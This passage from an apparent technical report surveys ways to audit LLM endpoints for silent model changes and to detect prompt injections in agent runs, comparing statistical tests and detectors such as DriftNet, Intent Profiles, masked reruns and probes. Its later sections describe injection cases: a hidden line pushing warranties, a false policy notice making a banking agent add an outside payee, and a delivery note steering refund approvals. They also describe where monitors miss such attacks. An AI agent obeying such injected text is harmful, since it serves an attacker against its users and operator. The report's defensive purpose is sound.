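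$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i-\bar a'_i\right|$$

Suppose three candidate tokens had average log probabilities of −0.50, −1.60 and −2.90 last week, and −0.46, −1.68 and −2.93 this week. The absolute differences are 0.04, 0.08 and 0.03, so their mean, $S$, is 0.05. The auditor then uses a permutation test, as in Model Equality Testing, to estimate how often chance alone would produce a value at least that large. If a token is missing from one of the lists, the auditor fills the gap with the lowest log probability in that list.

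To find out how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It takes a model and produces 58 altered versions, with changes that range from tiny to severe:

- fine-tuning for between 1 and 512 steps, with one example per step;
- the same training with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added numbers instead of all the weights;
- deleting a share of the weights, from about a thousandth to all of them;
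- adding random noise to every weight.

The training examples are ordinary conversations with GPT-4, which makes the fine-tuning realistic and hard to detect. The experiments covered 290 altered versions of five open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. The researchers scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. Each test used ten answers per prompt from each version.

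| Method | AUC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices and one answer to each prompt every hour. The method's AUC is only slightly higher than that of the algebra questions, and the confidence intervals overlap, so its main advantage is the lower price. But it was far more sensitive to some small changes. It still worked well when the researchers had deleted only a thousandth of the weights, while the algebra questions needed a sixteenth of the weights to be deleted and Model Equality Testing needed half. The researchers report that the method detects even a single step of fine-tuning.

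Every method had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning. In one small model, a single step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as a single LoRA step, and it took 256 LoRA steps to cover the same distance. All these results come from models running on the researchers' own machines with simulated traffic. A commercial service may route successive requests to different hardware, which adds noise.

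The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. Nobody has confirmed any of the 37. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

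The rule for these live endpoints was much less sensitive than the benchmark test. It compared each set of 24 hourly answers with the previous 24 and raised an alarm only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means the candidates' probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. A single step of fine-tuning would almost certainly change them by less, so the 37 suspected changes probably include only large ones.

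None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change. One of them was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, for which Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 configuration labels the following spring. Both findings can be true because if requests constantly rotate through the same set of configurations, any two days contain a similar mixture and the averages stay the same.

The method's main limitation is access, since only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service. Cai and colleagues doubt that auditors can rely on log probabilities at all, for reasons that a later section explains.

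### B3IT and border inputs

B3IT, which Chauvin and colleagues introduced in February 2026, needs only the model's text output. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens nearly tie for the highest score.

The method relies on dividing every score by the temperature, $T$. At temperature 1, a shift of 0.1 between two tied tokens changes the probabilities from 50–50 to 52.5–47.5. At temperature 0.02, the same shift becomes 5 and the favoured token appears 99.3% of the time, so the auditor would see an even mixture of two answers become almost always one answer. On an ordinary prompt, where the top token leads by 1, that token appears practically every time both before and after the change, so the auditor sees no difference.

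The researchers prove a general version of this. For two candidate tokens, the strength of the evidence in one answer simplifies to

$$\frac{\delta^2\,p(1-p)}{T^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the small shift in the gap between the scores and $p$ is the probability of the first token. At a tie, $p$ is one half at every temperature, so lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.1 makes the evidence 100 times stronger. If the gap is 1 instead, $p(1-p)$ shrinks faster than $T^2$ and the evidence becomes about 40 times weaker.

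Exact ties should almost never happen, but computers round the scores and server load shifts them slightly, so a near-tie produces different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. To find border inputs, the auditor sends very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most endpoints. She then sends each border input 50 times to record its normal mix of answers.

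For each later check, she sends five border inputs three times each. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm if any answer appears in one set but not the other. But three answers from an unchanged two-way tie are all the same 25% of the time, so with five border inputs this rule would raise a false alarm in about 76% of checks. In their experiments, the researchers instead measured the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the answers' shares, and averaged it over the prompts. If the answers change from an even split between two to only one of them, the distance is 0.5.

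On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing at temperature zero reached only 0.61 at a similar cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. For a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87. That is impressive for 15 one-word answers, but the test would still rate an unchanged model as more suspicious than the changed one in about one comparison out of eight.

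The researchers found at least one border input on 102 of 131 commercial endpoints (78%). The search failed on two endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning, and with it the first token. A border input on one endpoint was more likely than other prompts to be a border input at another provider of the same model (an odds ratio of 2.4), but hardly more likely to be one for a different model (1.07). Such a sensitive probe can be expected to depend on the model, so the auditor has to search again after a change, because the old ties have probably broken.

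In an earlier trial, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition. One change matched the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to one with 14 billion, rather than fine-tuning the original.

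### Stability Monitor and energy distance

Stability Monitor, the system that *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* introduces, also works from text alone but keeps the same prompts for every endpoint. Each fingerprint takes 800 requests. The software converts the first token of each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar tokens lie close together. For each prompt, it then compares two fingerprints by their *energy distance*:

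$$E=2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

$X$ and $X'$ are embeddings of two answers from the earlier fingerprint, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are embeddings of two answers from the later one. The energy distance is closely related to the maximum mean discrepancy, but it averages distances instead of similarities. Both should be close to zero if nothing has changed. In the earlier example with "7" and "3", both equal 0.02 if the two answers are a distance of 1 apart.

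The software adds up the distances over all prompts and calculates a p-value with a permutation test. It compares every new fingerprint with the same baseline and accumulates the evidence. When the evidence passes a threshold, the software records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

The developers tested five kinds of change on a model they hosted themselves, with one fingerprint an hour:

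| Change | Example | Detected at |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | First fingerprint |
| Version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | First fingerprint |
| Serving software | vLLM to Transformers | First fingerprint |
| Quantisation | Qwen2.5-14B from 16 to 8 bits | First fingerprint |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18th fingerprint |

Stability Monitor needed 14,400 requests to detect the temperature change. One fingerprint evidently wasn't enough, which shows the value of accumulating evidence. It raised no false alarms, but the tests were short. They also didn't include fine-tuning, so whether Stability Monitor can detect it is still unknown.

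*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* also compared companies that hosted the same open-weight model, Kimi K2. On 27 and 28 November 2025, each provider's fingerprints resembled one another more than they resembled any other provider's. An auditor who switched providers could therefore see a change even though the declared model was the same. During that month, the endpoint of Moonshot, which developed the model, never triggered an alarm, while almost every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint did. The paper acknowledges that such constant variation makes it harder to distinguish an endpoint that has changed from one that is always somewhat unstable.

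In December, the monitor flagged an endpoint run by the provider Parasail. The company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but it didn't mean anything was wrong with the model. None of the three monitors has been confirmed to have detected fine-tuning on a commercial endpoint, so the only evidence that they can comes from controlled experiments.

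### What each monitor needs

| | Log probability tracking | B3IT | Stability Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output required | Log probabilities | Text at or near temperature zero | Text |
| Preparation | None | Search for border inputs | None |
| Probes after a change | The same | New search | The same |
| Requests a year, if hourly | 8,760 | 131,400 | 7 million |
| Least fine-tuning tested | One step | One step | None |

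The figure for log probability tracking assumes one request an hour, so comparing two sets of 24 requests covers two days. If the endpoint returns log probabilities, there is little reason not to use them. Otherwise, B3IT needs far fewer requests than Stability Monitor, but the auditor has to replace its probes after every change, which interrupts the record. With fixed prompts, she can compare any two dates directly. Stability Monitor's developers typically take a fingerprint every few hours rather than hourly, which requires fewer requests but delays detection.

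All three monitors can also be too sensitive, since one step of training may not change the answers in any way a customer would notice. None of them identifies the cause of a change. An alarm is therefore best treated as a reason to run a more expensive test.

### False alarms from repeated tests

A monitor runs the same test again and again, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the auditor tests an unchanged endpoint once a day at a 5% false alarm rate. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

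$$1-0.95^{30}\approx 0.79$$

With hourly tests, a false alarm within the month is practically certain. Tests that share a baseline aren't fully independent, so the exact figures would differ. The auditor could divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which for daily tests means requiring a p-value below about 0.0017. But she would then have to fix the number of tests in advance, and she would miss more small changes.

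To flag a change on live endpoints, log probability tracking required a deviation of 12 standard deviations, and B3IT required the change to last four days. Both rules probably prevent many false alarms, but neither has a known false alarm rate.

### Testing by betting

A *sequential test* lets the auditor check the result after every answer and stop at any time without raising the overall false alarm rate. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) bases its test on an imaginary gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the system has changed. If it hasn't, the bets are fair and the gambler can't expect to make money, so a large fortune is evidence of a change.

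For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the baseline model and one from the current system. A scoring program rates both answers from 0 to 1 on the behaviour of interest, such as how toxic they are. If the scores are $b_t$ and $b'_t$, the wealth becomes

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\times\frac{1+\phi(b_t)-\phi(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The function $\phi$ determines each bet, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, which is zero if the auditor accepts no change. A small neural network learns $\phi$ from earlier answers only, so no bet depends on the answer it is placed on.

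Suppose the score is 1 if the shop's agent rejects a late refund claim and 0 if it doesn't. The network outputs $\phi(1)=-0.2$ and $\phi(0)=0.2$, which amounts to a bet that the current version rejects more claims than the baseline. If both versions make the same decision, the wealth doesn't change. The wealth is multiplied by 1.4 if only the current version rejects the claim, and by 0.6 if only the baseline does. If the model hasn't changed, these two outcomes are equally common and the average multiplier is 1.

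*Ville's inequality* implies that if the system hasn't changed, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. To keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, the auditor raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20. This limit holds however long she continues and however often she looks. If the rejection rate has risen from 10% to 40%, this bet typically reaches 20 after about 33 claims.

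Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion weights on unsafe answers and saved ten checkpoints of each. With its tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time. They used LoRA with a learning rate 200 times that in TinyChange, so LoRA fine-tuning may often be easier to detect in practice than that benchmark suggests.

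On unchanged models, the sequential test raised a false alarm in 4.2% of runs for Llama and none for Mistral or Gemma. Repeating a conventional test after every batch gave rates of 8.3%, 0% and 8.3%, respectively. With 24 runs per model, the two methods differed by at most two runs on any model, so the mathematics supports the sequential test more strongly than this comparison does.

### Setting the tolerance

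With a positive tolerance, the null hypothesis again allows a change of at most $\varepsilon$, measured as the largest difference in average $\phi$ that the network could find between the two sets of scores. Dividing by $e^{\varepsilon}$ slightly reduces the gambler's wealth at every prompt, so the wealth grows in the long run only if the change is larger than the tolerance. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the bet in the refund example would need about 74 claims instead of 33.

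The tolerance has no obvious meaning to a customer, so Richter and colleagues derived it from a change the auditor would accept. They measured how much Llama 3's behavior changed when they altered only its sampling settings, which gave a value of 0.0038. They then fine-tuned five versions of the model, each on a different set of tasks chosen without regard to toxicity. With this tolerance and 4,000 prompts, the test detected an increase in toxicity in all five. The largest increase came from a set that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, and it was larger than the increase in a version trained to refuse less often.

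An audit's result can depend on which change is used to set the tolerance. In a translation audit, the researchers tolerated as much change as adding examples to the prompt would cause. For the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, the tolerance was 0.0072, and after 100 prompts the test distinguished the model from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that translated better, in nearly all runs. Adding examples had a much larger effect on the 70-billion-weight version, so its tolerance was 0.0604. The test found no significant difference between that version and Aya-23-35B, a larger version of the multilingual model, in up to 600 prompts.

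The method needs answers from the baseline model throughout. If a provider updates a closed model in place, the auditor can no longer query the old version and would have to rely on answers she saved earlier. She also needs a program that scores the behaviour she wants to monitor, since a toxicity test wouldn't detect a change in refund decisions. The method isn't designed to detect behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger, which a later section covers.

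### Slow drift and the rolling baseline

Suppose the provider trains model A a little every night, and the log probabilities move by an average of 0.02 a day, always in the same direction. The live rule for log probability tracking compares each day with the one before, so $S$ stays near 0.02 and never approaches 1.0. After 50 days, the total change is 1.0, which might have raised an alarm if it had happened overnight. The rule misses it because the baseline moves too, as the 90-day average did in the AEBA example. The auditor can catch this drift without extra queries by also comparing each day's log probabilities with those from the first day.

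B3IT keeps its reference until the auditor replaces it, and the ties at its border inputs would probably break within days. But once a border input has collapsed to one answer, further drift in the same direction has no visible effect, so the alarm doesn't show how far the model eventually moves. When the auditor searches for new border inputs, she records the drifted model as normal.

Stability Monitor compares each fingerprint with a fixed baseline, so evidence of slow drift should accumulate until it triggers an alarm. The latest fingerprint then becomes the new baseline, and the log may therefore show many small changes, none of which looks serious. An auditor who keeps the original fingerprint can measure the total change by comparing it with the newest one.

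The betting test also uses a fixed baseline, but if the tolerance is above zero, a long period without drift makes the test slower to detect later drift. With a tolerance of 0.0038, a gambler who places no bets for 1,000 prompts still loses almost 98% of the starting wealth. If the model then drifts past the tolerance, the wealth has to grow about 900-fold to reach the alarm threshold of 20. To avoid this, the auditor could restart the test every month with the original baseline and a wealth of 1. But twelve tests a year, each with a false alarm rate of up to 5%, would bring back the repeated-testing problem and could produce a yearly false alarm rate of up to 46%. Raising the alarm threshold to 240 would keep the yearly rate below 5% but make detection somewhat slower.

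## Detecting injected instructions

The monitors in the previous section check whether the model has changed, but a system's behaviour can also change because of what the model reads. For example, the seller's hidden line made the shop's agent recommend a warranty.

Researchers want identity tests such as LLMmap and LIDAR to recognise a model despite injected instructions. But an auditor who wants to find those instructions needs measurements that respond to them.

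### Lasting and passing injections

A *lasting* injection is in something the agent loads repeatedly, such as its system prompt or memory. A *passing* injection is in a document or tool result that the agent reads during one task. The hidden line in the product description is a passing injection, because it affects only conversations in which the agent opens that page. If the agent saves the line as a note in its memory, it becomes a lasting injection and may affect customers who never asked about the product. (How long a change lasts also helps to identify its cause, as the next section explains.)

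An altered system prompt is present every time the agent answers, including when an auditor sends it a probe. She can therefore send the same probes every week and compare the answers with those from the declared prompt. These probes won't reveal a temporary injection from a page unless one of them happens to lead the agent to that page, so she also has to examine the trajectories of real tasks. Memory can be hard to test because her probes may never bring up an altered note if the harness keeps separate notes for each customer or loads a note only when it seems relevant.

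### Exposure and obedience

An agent is *exposed* to an injection when the injected text enters its context, and it *obeys* the injection when it acts on that text. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, make this distinction formal. They write $C(a_t,h_t,P)=1$ if action $a_t$, taken in context $h_t$, is consistent with the agent's purpose $P$, and 0 if it isn't. A run departs from its purpose if

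$$C(a_t,h_t,P)=0 \quad \text{for at least one step } t$$

Injected text is part of the context $h_t$, so its presence alone doesn't count as a departure. The agent departs only if it does something that conflicts with its purpose.

The difference matters because agents ignore many injections. Copty and colleagues ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and attacked it in 10,439 runs. The attack succeeded in 2,480 of them, or 23.8%. An alarm that responded to every exposure would have flagged about four times as many runs as the attackers actually won. (AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's whole task, so the other runs may include some partial obedience.)

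If the shop learns that its agent was exposed to an injected instruction, it can clean the product page, and if it learns that the agent obeyed, it can reverse the actions that followed. Comparing the agent's behaviour with the declared model's can detect obedience but not exposure alone, because an agent that reads an injected instruction and carries on with its task is behaving as declared.

### How much a system prompt changes the answers

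An auditor can detect a lasting injection from answers alone only if the system prompt leaves a measurable trace in them. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured that trace to help companies recognise stolen copies of their prompts. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a declared prompt is still in place.

The experiments used questions from eight standard test sets and four models, one each from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each test set had three system prompts written for it: an original, a paraphrase of the original, and an unrelated prompt for a different task in the same field. The experiments covered 288,000 responses.

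For question $k$, the researchers average the embeddings of three answers under the original prompt to get $\mu_k$. They do the same for the system under suspicion ($\mu_k^*$) and for the unrelated prompt ($\mu_k^u$), and compare the results by cosine similarity:

$$\delta_k=\cos(\mu_k,\mu_k^*)-\cos(\mu_k,\mu_k^u)$$

The subtraction is necessary because any two answers to the same factual question resemble each other. When Claude answered questions from the MMLU exam, for example, answers given under the paraphrased prompt had an average similarity of about 0.94 to those given under the original, only 0.09 higher than the average of about 0.85 for the unrelated prompt.

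On average, the choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variance in the answers, excluding one test set that the researchers had loaded incorrectly. The share was 42.9% for school mathematics, where a prompt can change how a model sets out its working, but 1.7% for MMLU, where most questions have one correct answer.

Chen and colleagues measure detection by AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen question gives a larger gap for the paraphrased prompt than for an unrelated one. The AUC was 0.876 when the original and the copy ran on the same model, and averaged 0.725 when they ran on different models. An auditor would therefore find it harder to tell whether the declared prompt was still in use if the provider had also swapped the model.

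The researchers send 25 questions and declare a match if the gap is positive on more than half. When the prompt was a copy, the gap was positive for 78.6% of questions, so this rule would almost always identify a copy if the questions were independent. But an unrelated prompt should have an average gap of about zero and could easily be declared a match by chance, so an auditor would want a stricter threshold.

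One added sentence could defeat the method. The researchers put an instruction to use a formal academic tone in front of the copied prompt. On MNLI, a test with short answers about whether one statement follows from another, the AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.547, which is little better than guessing. On MMLU it hardly changed (0.855 to 0.863). Complete rewrites of the prompt that kept its instructions did much less damage, and the AUC stayed at 0.889 or higher on all six test sets.

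An auditor looking for injections could therefore mistake a harmless change of tone for a different prompt. Adding an instruction to recommend one seller's warranty, by contrast, would change almost none of the answers. Chen and colleagues compared whole prompts and did not test small insertions of this kind or agents. The rank-based test described earlier detected a hidden prompt that disabled safety rules, but such a prompt probably changes the answers to many more questions.

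Choosing questions carefully could make up for part of this. The average gap was 0.199 on questions where the original and unrelated prompts led to clearly different answers (a similarity below 0.7), but only 0.011 where the answers were nearly alike (above 0.85). The shop's auditor doesn't know what an attacker has added, but she can guess what an attacker would want and ask about refunds, payments and product recommendations instead of general knowledge.

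### Comparing a run with clean runs

To detect a temporary injection, the auditor compares the trajectory of a real task with a standard, such as a set of clean runs in which the same agent did the same kind of task without injected text. She could record how many tools the agent normally calls, in what order and with how much variety, and flag runs outside the usual range.

In an undated conference abstract, Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reports testing this idea on 656 runs of Claude Sonnet, Opus and Haiku. On well-defined tasks, every run the method flagged had misbehaved (100% *precision*). The method stopped working on vague tasks, presumably because clean runs also vary a lot when the agent has many choices. About 30% of the misaligned runs had normal tool calls, and Datadog detected them only by comparing outputs. The abstract doesn't define misbehaviour or state how many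 bad runs the method caught, and precision can be 100% even if the method missed most of them.

### AgentDrift: labels for every step

To measure misses as well as false alarms, researchers need trajectories in which they know what happened at each step. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) provides 12,536 of these, with 71,024 labelled steps, covering email, banking, web, coding and medical agents. A single language model, Llama-3.3-70B, generated every trajectory, including the tool results, so no real agent took part.

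The collection has 4,000 ordinary trajectories, 5,536 in which the agent obeys an injection, and 1,500 in which it reads an injection and refuses it. The remaining 1,500 contain harmless requests that resemble injections, such as a colleague asking the agent to send a report to the company's own audit address. Each step has one of four labels: benign, injection point (the agent reads text that it will later act on), hijacked (an action serves the attacker), or failed injection (the agent reads injected text and refuses).

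In one example, a customer asks a banking agent about a loan. A routine fee lookup returns a false policy notice along with the fees, and the agent responds by adding an outside address to the list of payment recipients. Adding a recipient is a normal banking action, so it stands out only because the customer didn't ask for it and the address doesn't belong to the bank.

Agents in the data obey injected instructions in three ways. In a full hijack, every step after the injection serves the attacker. In a partial hijack, the agent obeys for one or two steps and then returns to its task. In a delayed execution, it continues normally for a while, takes one hijacked step and carries on.

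Suspicious wording is a poor indicator of a successful attack. At least one term from a list of 26 suspicious keywords appeared in 97.3% of the look-alikes and 94.7% of the resisted attacks, but in only 71.0% of the successful attacks. A language model asked to check the labels rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 look-alikes, often because they contained suspicious content. A manual check of 1,200 trajectories found that 99.6% of the labels were correct, which suggests that the model was wrong.

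### DriftNet

In *DriftNet*, the same two researchers, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), then trained a detector on these data. They wanted it to work from the log of a finished run, without access to the agent's model.

DriftNet uses an existing sentence encoder to convert each step, including the tool call, its result and the agent's written reasoning, into 768 numbers. It adds four numbers that indicate whether the agent's action involves an email address and whether that address or a web address is outside the user's known contacts and organisation. A small Transformer (the type of neural network that language models use) with fewer than two million trained weights processes all the steps together. It produces one verdict for the whole trajectory and one of the four labels for each step. Because it processes the steps together, the network can connect a payment that may look normal on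 its own with a notice that the agent read two steps earlier.

The researchers tested DriftNet on 1,722 trajectories whose tasks did not appear in training. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier on six surface features, such as the number of outside recipients and suspicious keywords. The table gives the share of each kind of trajectory that each method flagged as compromised:

| Kind of trajectory | Surface features | DriftNet |
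|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Partial hijack | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Delayed execution | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Resisted attack | 17.0% | 0% |
| Harmless look-alike | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary | 9.0% | 1.5% |

The surface classifier flagged resisted attacks almost twice as often as ordinary runs, because the injected text was still in the log. DriftNet flagged none of the 218 resisted attacks. For 98.7% of the successful attacks, it also found the exact step where the injection entered.

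These results probably overstate how well DriftNet would work elsewhere. Every trajectory involves a fictional user with a name, an employer and a list of contacts. Because of how the researchers generated the data, most of these users in four of the five fields appear in only one kind of trajectory. A lookup that finds the same user in the training data and repeats that user's usual label is right 86.9% of the time on DriftNet's test, without using any information about behaviour. Always giving the more common answer would be right 55.0% of the time. DriftNet's sentence encoder receives the names as input, so DriftNet could also have learned to link users to labels.

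The email trajectories are some evidence that DriftNet learned more than that. All kinds of email trajectory share the same fictional users, so their names can't be used to tell attacks from other trajectories. DriftNet still caught 98.7% of the email attacks and flagged only 0.5% of the other email trajectories.

The accuracy in locating the injection is more doubtful. In the full collection, the injected text comes at step 3 in 91% of full hijacks and at step 2 in nearly all partial hijacks and delayed executions. Guessing the step from which of these three forms the attack takes would be right about 95% of the time. For full hijacks, the researchers also told the generating model to write reasoning that showed the agent believing the injected text. DriftNet uses that reasoning as input, but a real agent might not write it, and an auditor might not receive it.

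DriftNet missed 12 attacks, and in 11 of them the hijacked actions were routine internal operations, such as freezing a card or moving an email to a folder. In nine of the 12, the step labelled as the injection point contained no recognisable instruction, so the label may have been wrong. The researchers did not test an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to avoid it.

### Comparing a run with the agent's purpose

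An auditor without clean runs can compare a trajectory with a description of what the agent is for. (AEBA's peer groups serve a similar function, but they show what similar agents do, not what the operator intended.) Copty and colleagues at Microsoft call this description an *Intent Profile*. A language model writes it from the organisation's policies, the duties of the agent's role and the developer's configuration. If these conflict, the organisation's policies take priority, followed by the role. The profile lists the agent's purpose, its permitted tasks, the conditions for using each tool, the data it may use and the behaviour it must avoid.

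This is stricter than checking permissions. The shop's agent may have permission to look up any order, but looking up a stranger's address for a curious customer would be outside its purpose. The profile can also catch an action that serves the user's request but exceeds the agent's role, which a comparison with the request alone would miss.

The researchers compared four monitors on AgentDojo. Each used GPT-4o to read a completed run and score it from 0 to 1. The first three in the table differed in what they received besides the run. The fourth, AlignmentCheck, is part of the open-source security package LlamaFirewall and checks the agent's actions against the user's request. *Recall* is the share of successful attacks that a monitor flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. All columns except AUC assume an alarm threshold of 0.5.

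| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run only | 65.3% | 70.1% | 67.6% | 0.843 |
| Run and agent configuration | 68.4% | 91.4% | 78.2% | 0.897 |
| Run and Intent Profile | 75.9% | 93.3% | 83.8% | 0.949 |
| AlignmentCheck | 95.9% | 91.2% | 93.5% | 0.909 |

The Intent Profile had the highest AUC and beat the raw configuration on every measure, so organising the information seems to help. But at the threshold of 0.5, an operator would have been better off with AlignmentCheck. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged only about 1% of the runs without a successful attack, while the profile-based monitor flagged about 9%. A higher threshold would reduce the profile's false alarms, and Copty and colleagues report that the profile did better over most of the range. The operator would need labelled runs to choose that threshold.

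Only 97 of the 10,536 usable runs had no attack in them, so almost all the negative examples were failed attacks. This makes the experiment a good test of whether the monitors can tell a model that obeyed an injected instruction from one that only saw it. It provides little evidence of how often either monitor would disrupt ordinary work with false alarms.

### Rerunning the task without the user's request

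MELON, a defence published in 2025, checks an agent's behaviour against a second run of the same agent. According to Pinjari and Saint-Germain, MELON masks the user's request in the second run and compares the agent's next action in the two runs. If the agent makes the same tool call in both, the call probably came from other text the agent read.

Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent to compare two kettles. The agent opens both product pages, one of which contains a hidden instruction to add a warranty to the customer's basket. In the masked run, the agent sees the same two pages but not the customer's request. If it still adds the warranty, MELON flags the action. If the customer asks for a warranty and the pages contain no hidden instruction, the agent has no reason to add one in the masked run, so the two runs differ and MELON does not flag the action.

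The comparison is meant to detect whether the agent obeys an injected instruction, because an instruction it ignores produces no matching call. The comparison also doesn't depend on whether the action is unusual for the agent. But the defender has to control the running agent and pay for extra model calls, while DriftNet needs only the log.

This check can flag legitimate actions and miss injected ones. If a customer asks the agent to follow the return instructions in an email, the email legitimately determines what the agent does, and the masked run might produce the same calls. An injected instruction might also take effect only in combination with the customer's request, for example by changing the quantity in an order she wants to place. The masked run would then contain no order to match. AttriGuard, a related defence from 2026, keeps the request but gives the agent a weakened version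 of what it has read, to test whether the tool call depends on that content.

### Reading the model's internal states

Anyone who hosts the model can also look for injections in its internal states. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of the intermediate numbers that a model computes, trained to be high when the model has just read injected text. (Elsewhere in this report, a probe is something the auditor sends to the system.) Running it takes very little extra compute, because the model computes those numbers anyway. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs such probes on tool results in many of its products.

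Probes trained and tested in the usual way looked almost perfect, with an AUC between 0.97 and 1.00 on six open models. Kale and Vishwanath then trained a classifier on seven numbers that describe only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. It reached an AUC between 0.91 and 0.98 without any access to the model. In these data, injections arrive at predictable moments and make the tool results longer, so a probe can score well by recognising those moments.

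The researchers checked this by giving the probes the same moment of the same task without the injection. In applications from the training data, the typical probe flagged 80% of these clean moments. It also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like attacks. Adding both kinds of example to the training data cut these rates to 17% and 11%. With an alarm threshold set on normal traffic, the retrained probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent.

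Even the improved probes were trained to recognise whether an agent had been exposed to injected instructions. With the main type of attack, agents carried out the attacker's task in only 9% to 30% of runs, so most correct alarms from such a probe would flag an agent that had not followed the injected instructions. The probes work best as a low-compute filter for choosing which runs to examine more closely.

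### An injected request for an ordinary action

The hardest case for these methods is an injected instruction that asks for something the agent often does anyway. Suppose the shop's agent approves 20% of late refund claims. A dishonest customer uses the delivery-note field of her order to tell the agent to approve her claim, and the agent approves 80% of the time when it reads this instruction. When she asks for a refund, the agent looks up the order, approves the claim and replies politely.

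The run has the same tool calls in the same order as the run for any other approved claim, so comparing it with clean runs doesn't reveal the injection. The overall refund rate won't help much either, because if one claim in 50 contains such a note, the approval rate rises only from 20% to 21.2%.

DriftNet's features for outside addresses don't help here, because the money goes to a known customer. DriftNet could still catch the attack without them. About a third of the attacks in AgentDrift involve no outside recipient or web address, and DriftNet missed only 12 of 775 attacks, so it must have caught most attacks of this kind. But it may have relied on the agent's written reasoning to do so. If the shop's agent writes only that the claim meets the conditions for a refund, DriftNet has much less evidence to use.

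AlignmentCheck compares the agent's action with the customer's request. She asked for a refund, so granting one doesn't stand out, as it would if she had asked only where her parcel was. An Intent Profile helps if it contains a precise condition that the claim clearly fails, such as a 30-day limit. But if the shop leaves late claims to the agent's judgment, approving one is within the agent's purpose.

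The masked rerun does better. The agent sees the delivery note without the customer's claim, and if it still approves a refund, as it did in the original run, the note contains an injected instruction. This works even though the agent approves refunds every day. It fails if the note only claims that the parcel arrived late, because the agent then has no reason to approve a refund without the customer's claim.

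The auditor can also run the agent on the same claim with and without the note. One pair of runs isn't enough, because the agent's decisions vary by chance. An approval with the note and a rejection without it would occur in 64% of pairs if the note has the effect described above and in 16% if it has none, so this result is four times as likely if the note matters. If the note does have that effect, ten runs of each kind should give about eight approvals with the note and two without, which would be fairly strong evidence that the note influenced the decision.

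A note can influence the agent without being an injection. A courier's genuine record of a late delivery might also raise the approval rate from 20% to 80%, as it should. The agent could behave identically whether the note is genuine or injected, so the auditor has to read the note and find out who wrote it.

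## Telling a model swap, fine-tuning and injected instructions apart

Suppose the shop's agent suddenly starts refusing late refund claims, and a test confirms that the change is not due to chance. The cause could be a model swap, fine-tuning or an injected instruction. The shop has to know which before it can decide whether to confront the provider, adjust its prompt or remove the instruction from a product page.

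The size of a change in behaviour doesn't reveal whether a model swap, fine-tuning or injected instructions caused it. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks can show that behaviour has changed but not why. Their hypothetical medical chatbot tells users with urgent symptoms to get immediate help 85% of the time. The rate rises to 90% after fine-tuning on medical facts, then falls to 20% after a change to the prompt. Somebody with all three versions can see that the drop came with the new prompt, but an outsider who tested only the first and last can't, because bad fine-tuning could have caused the same drop.

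### What an auditor can observe

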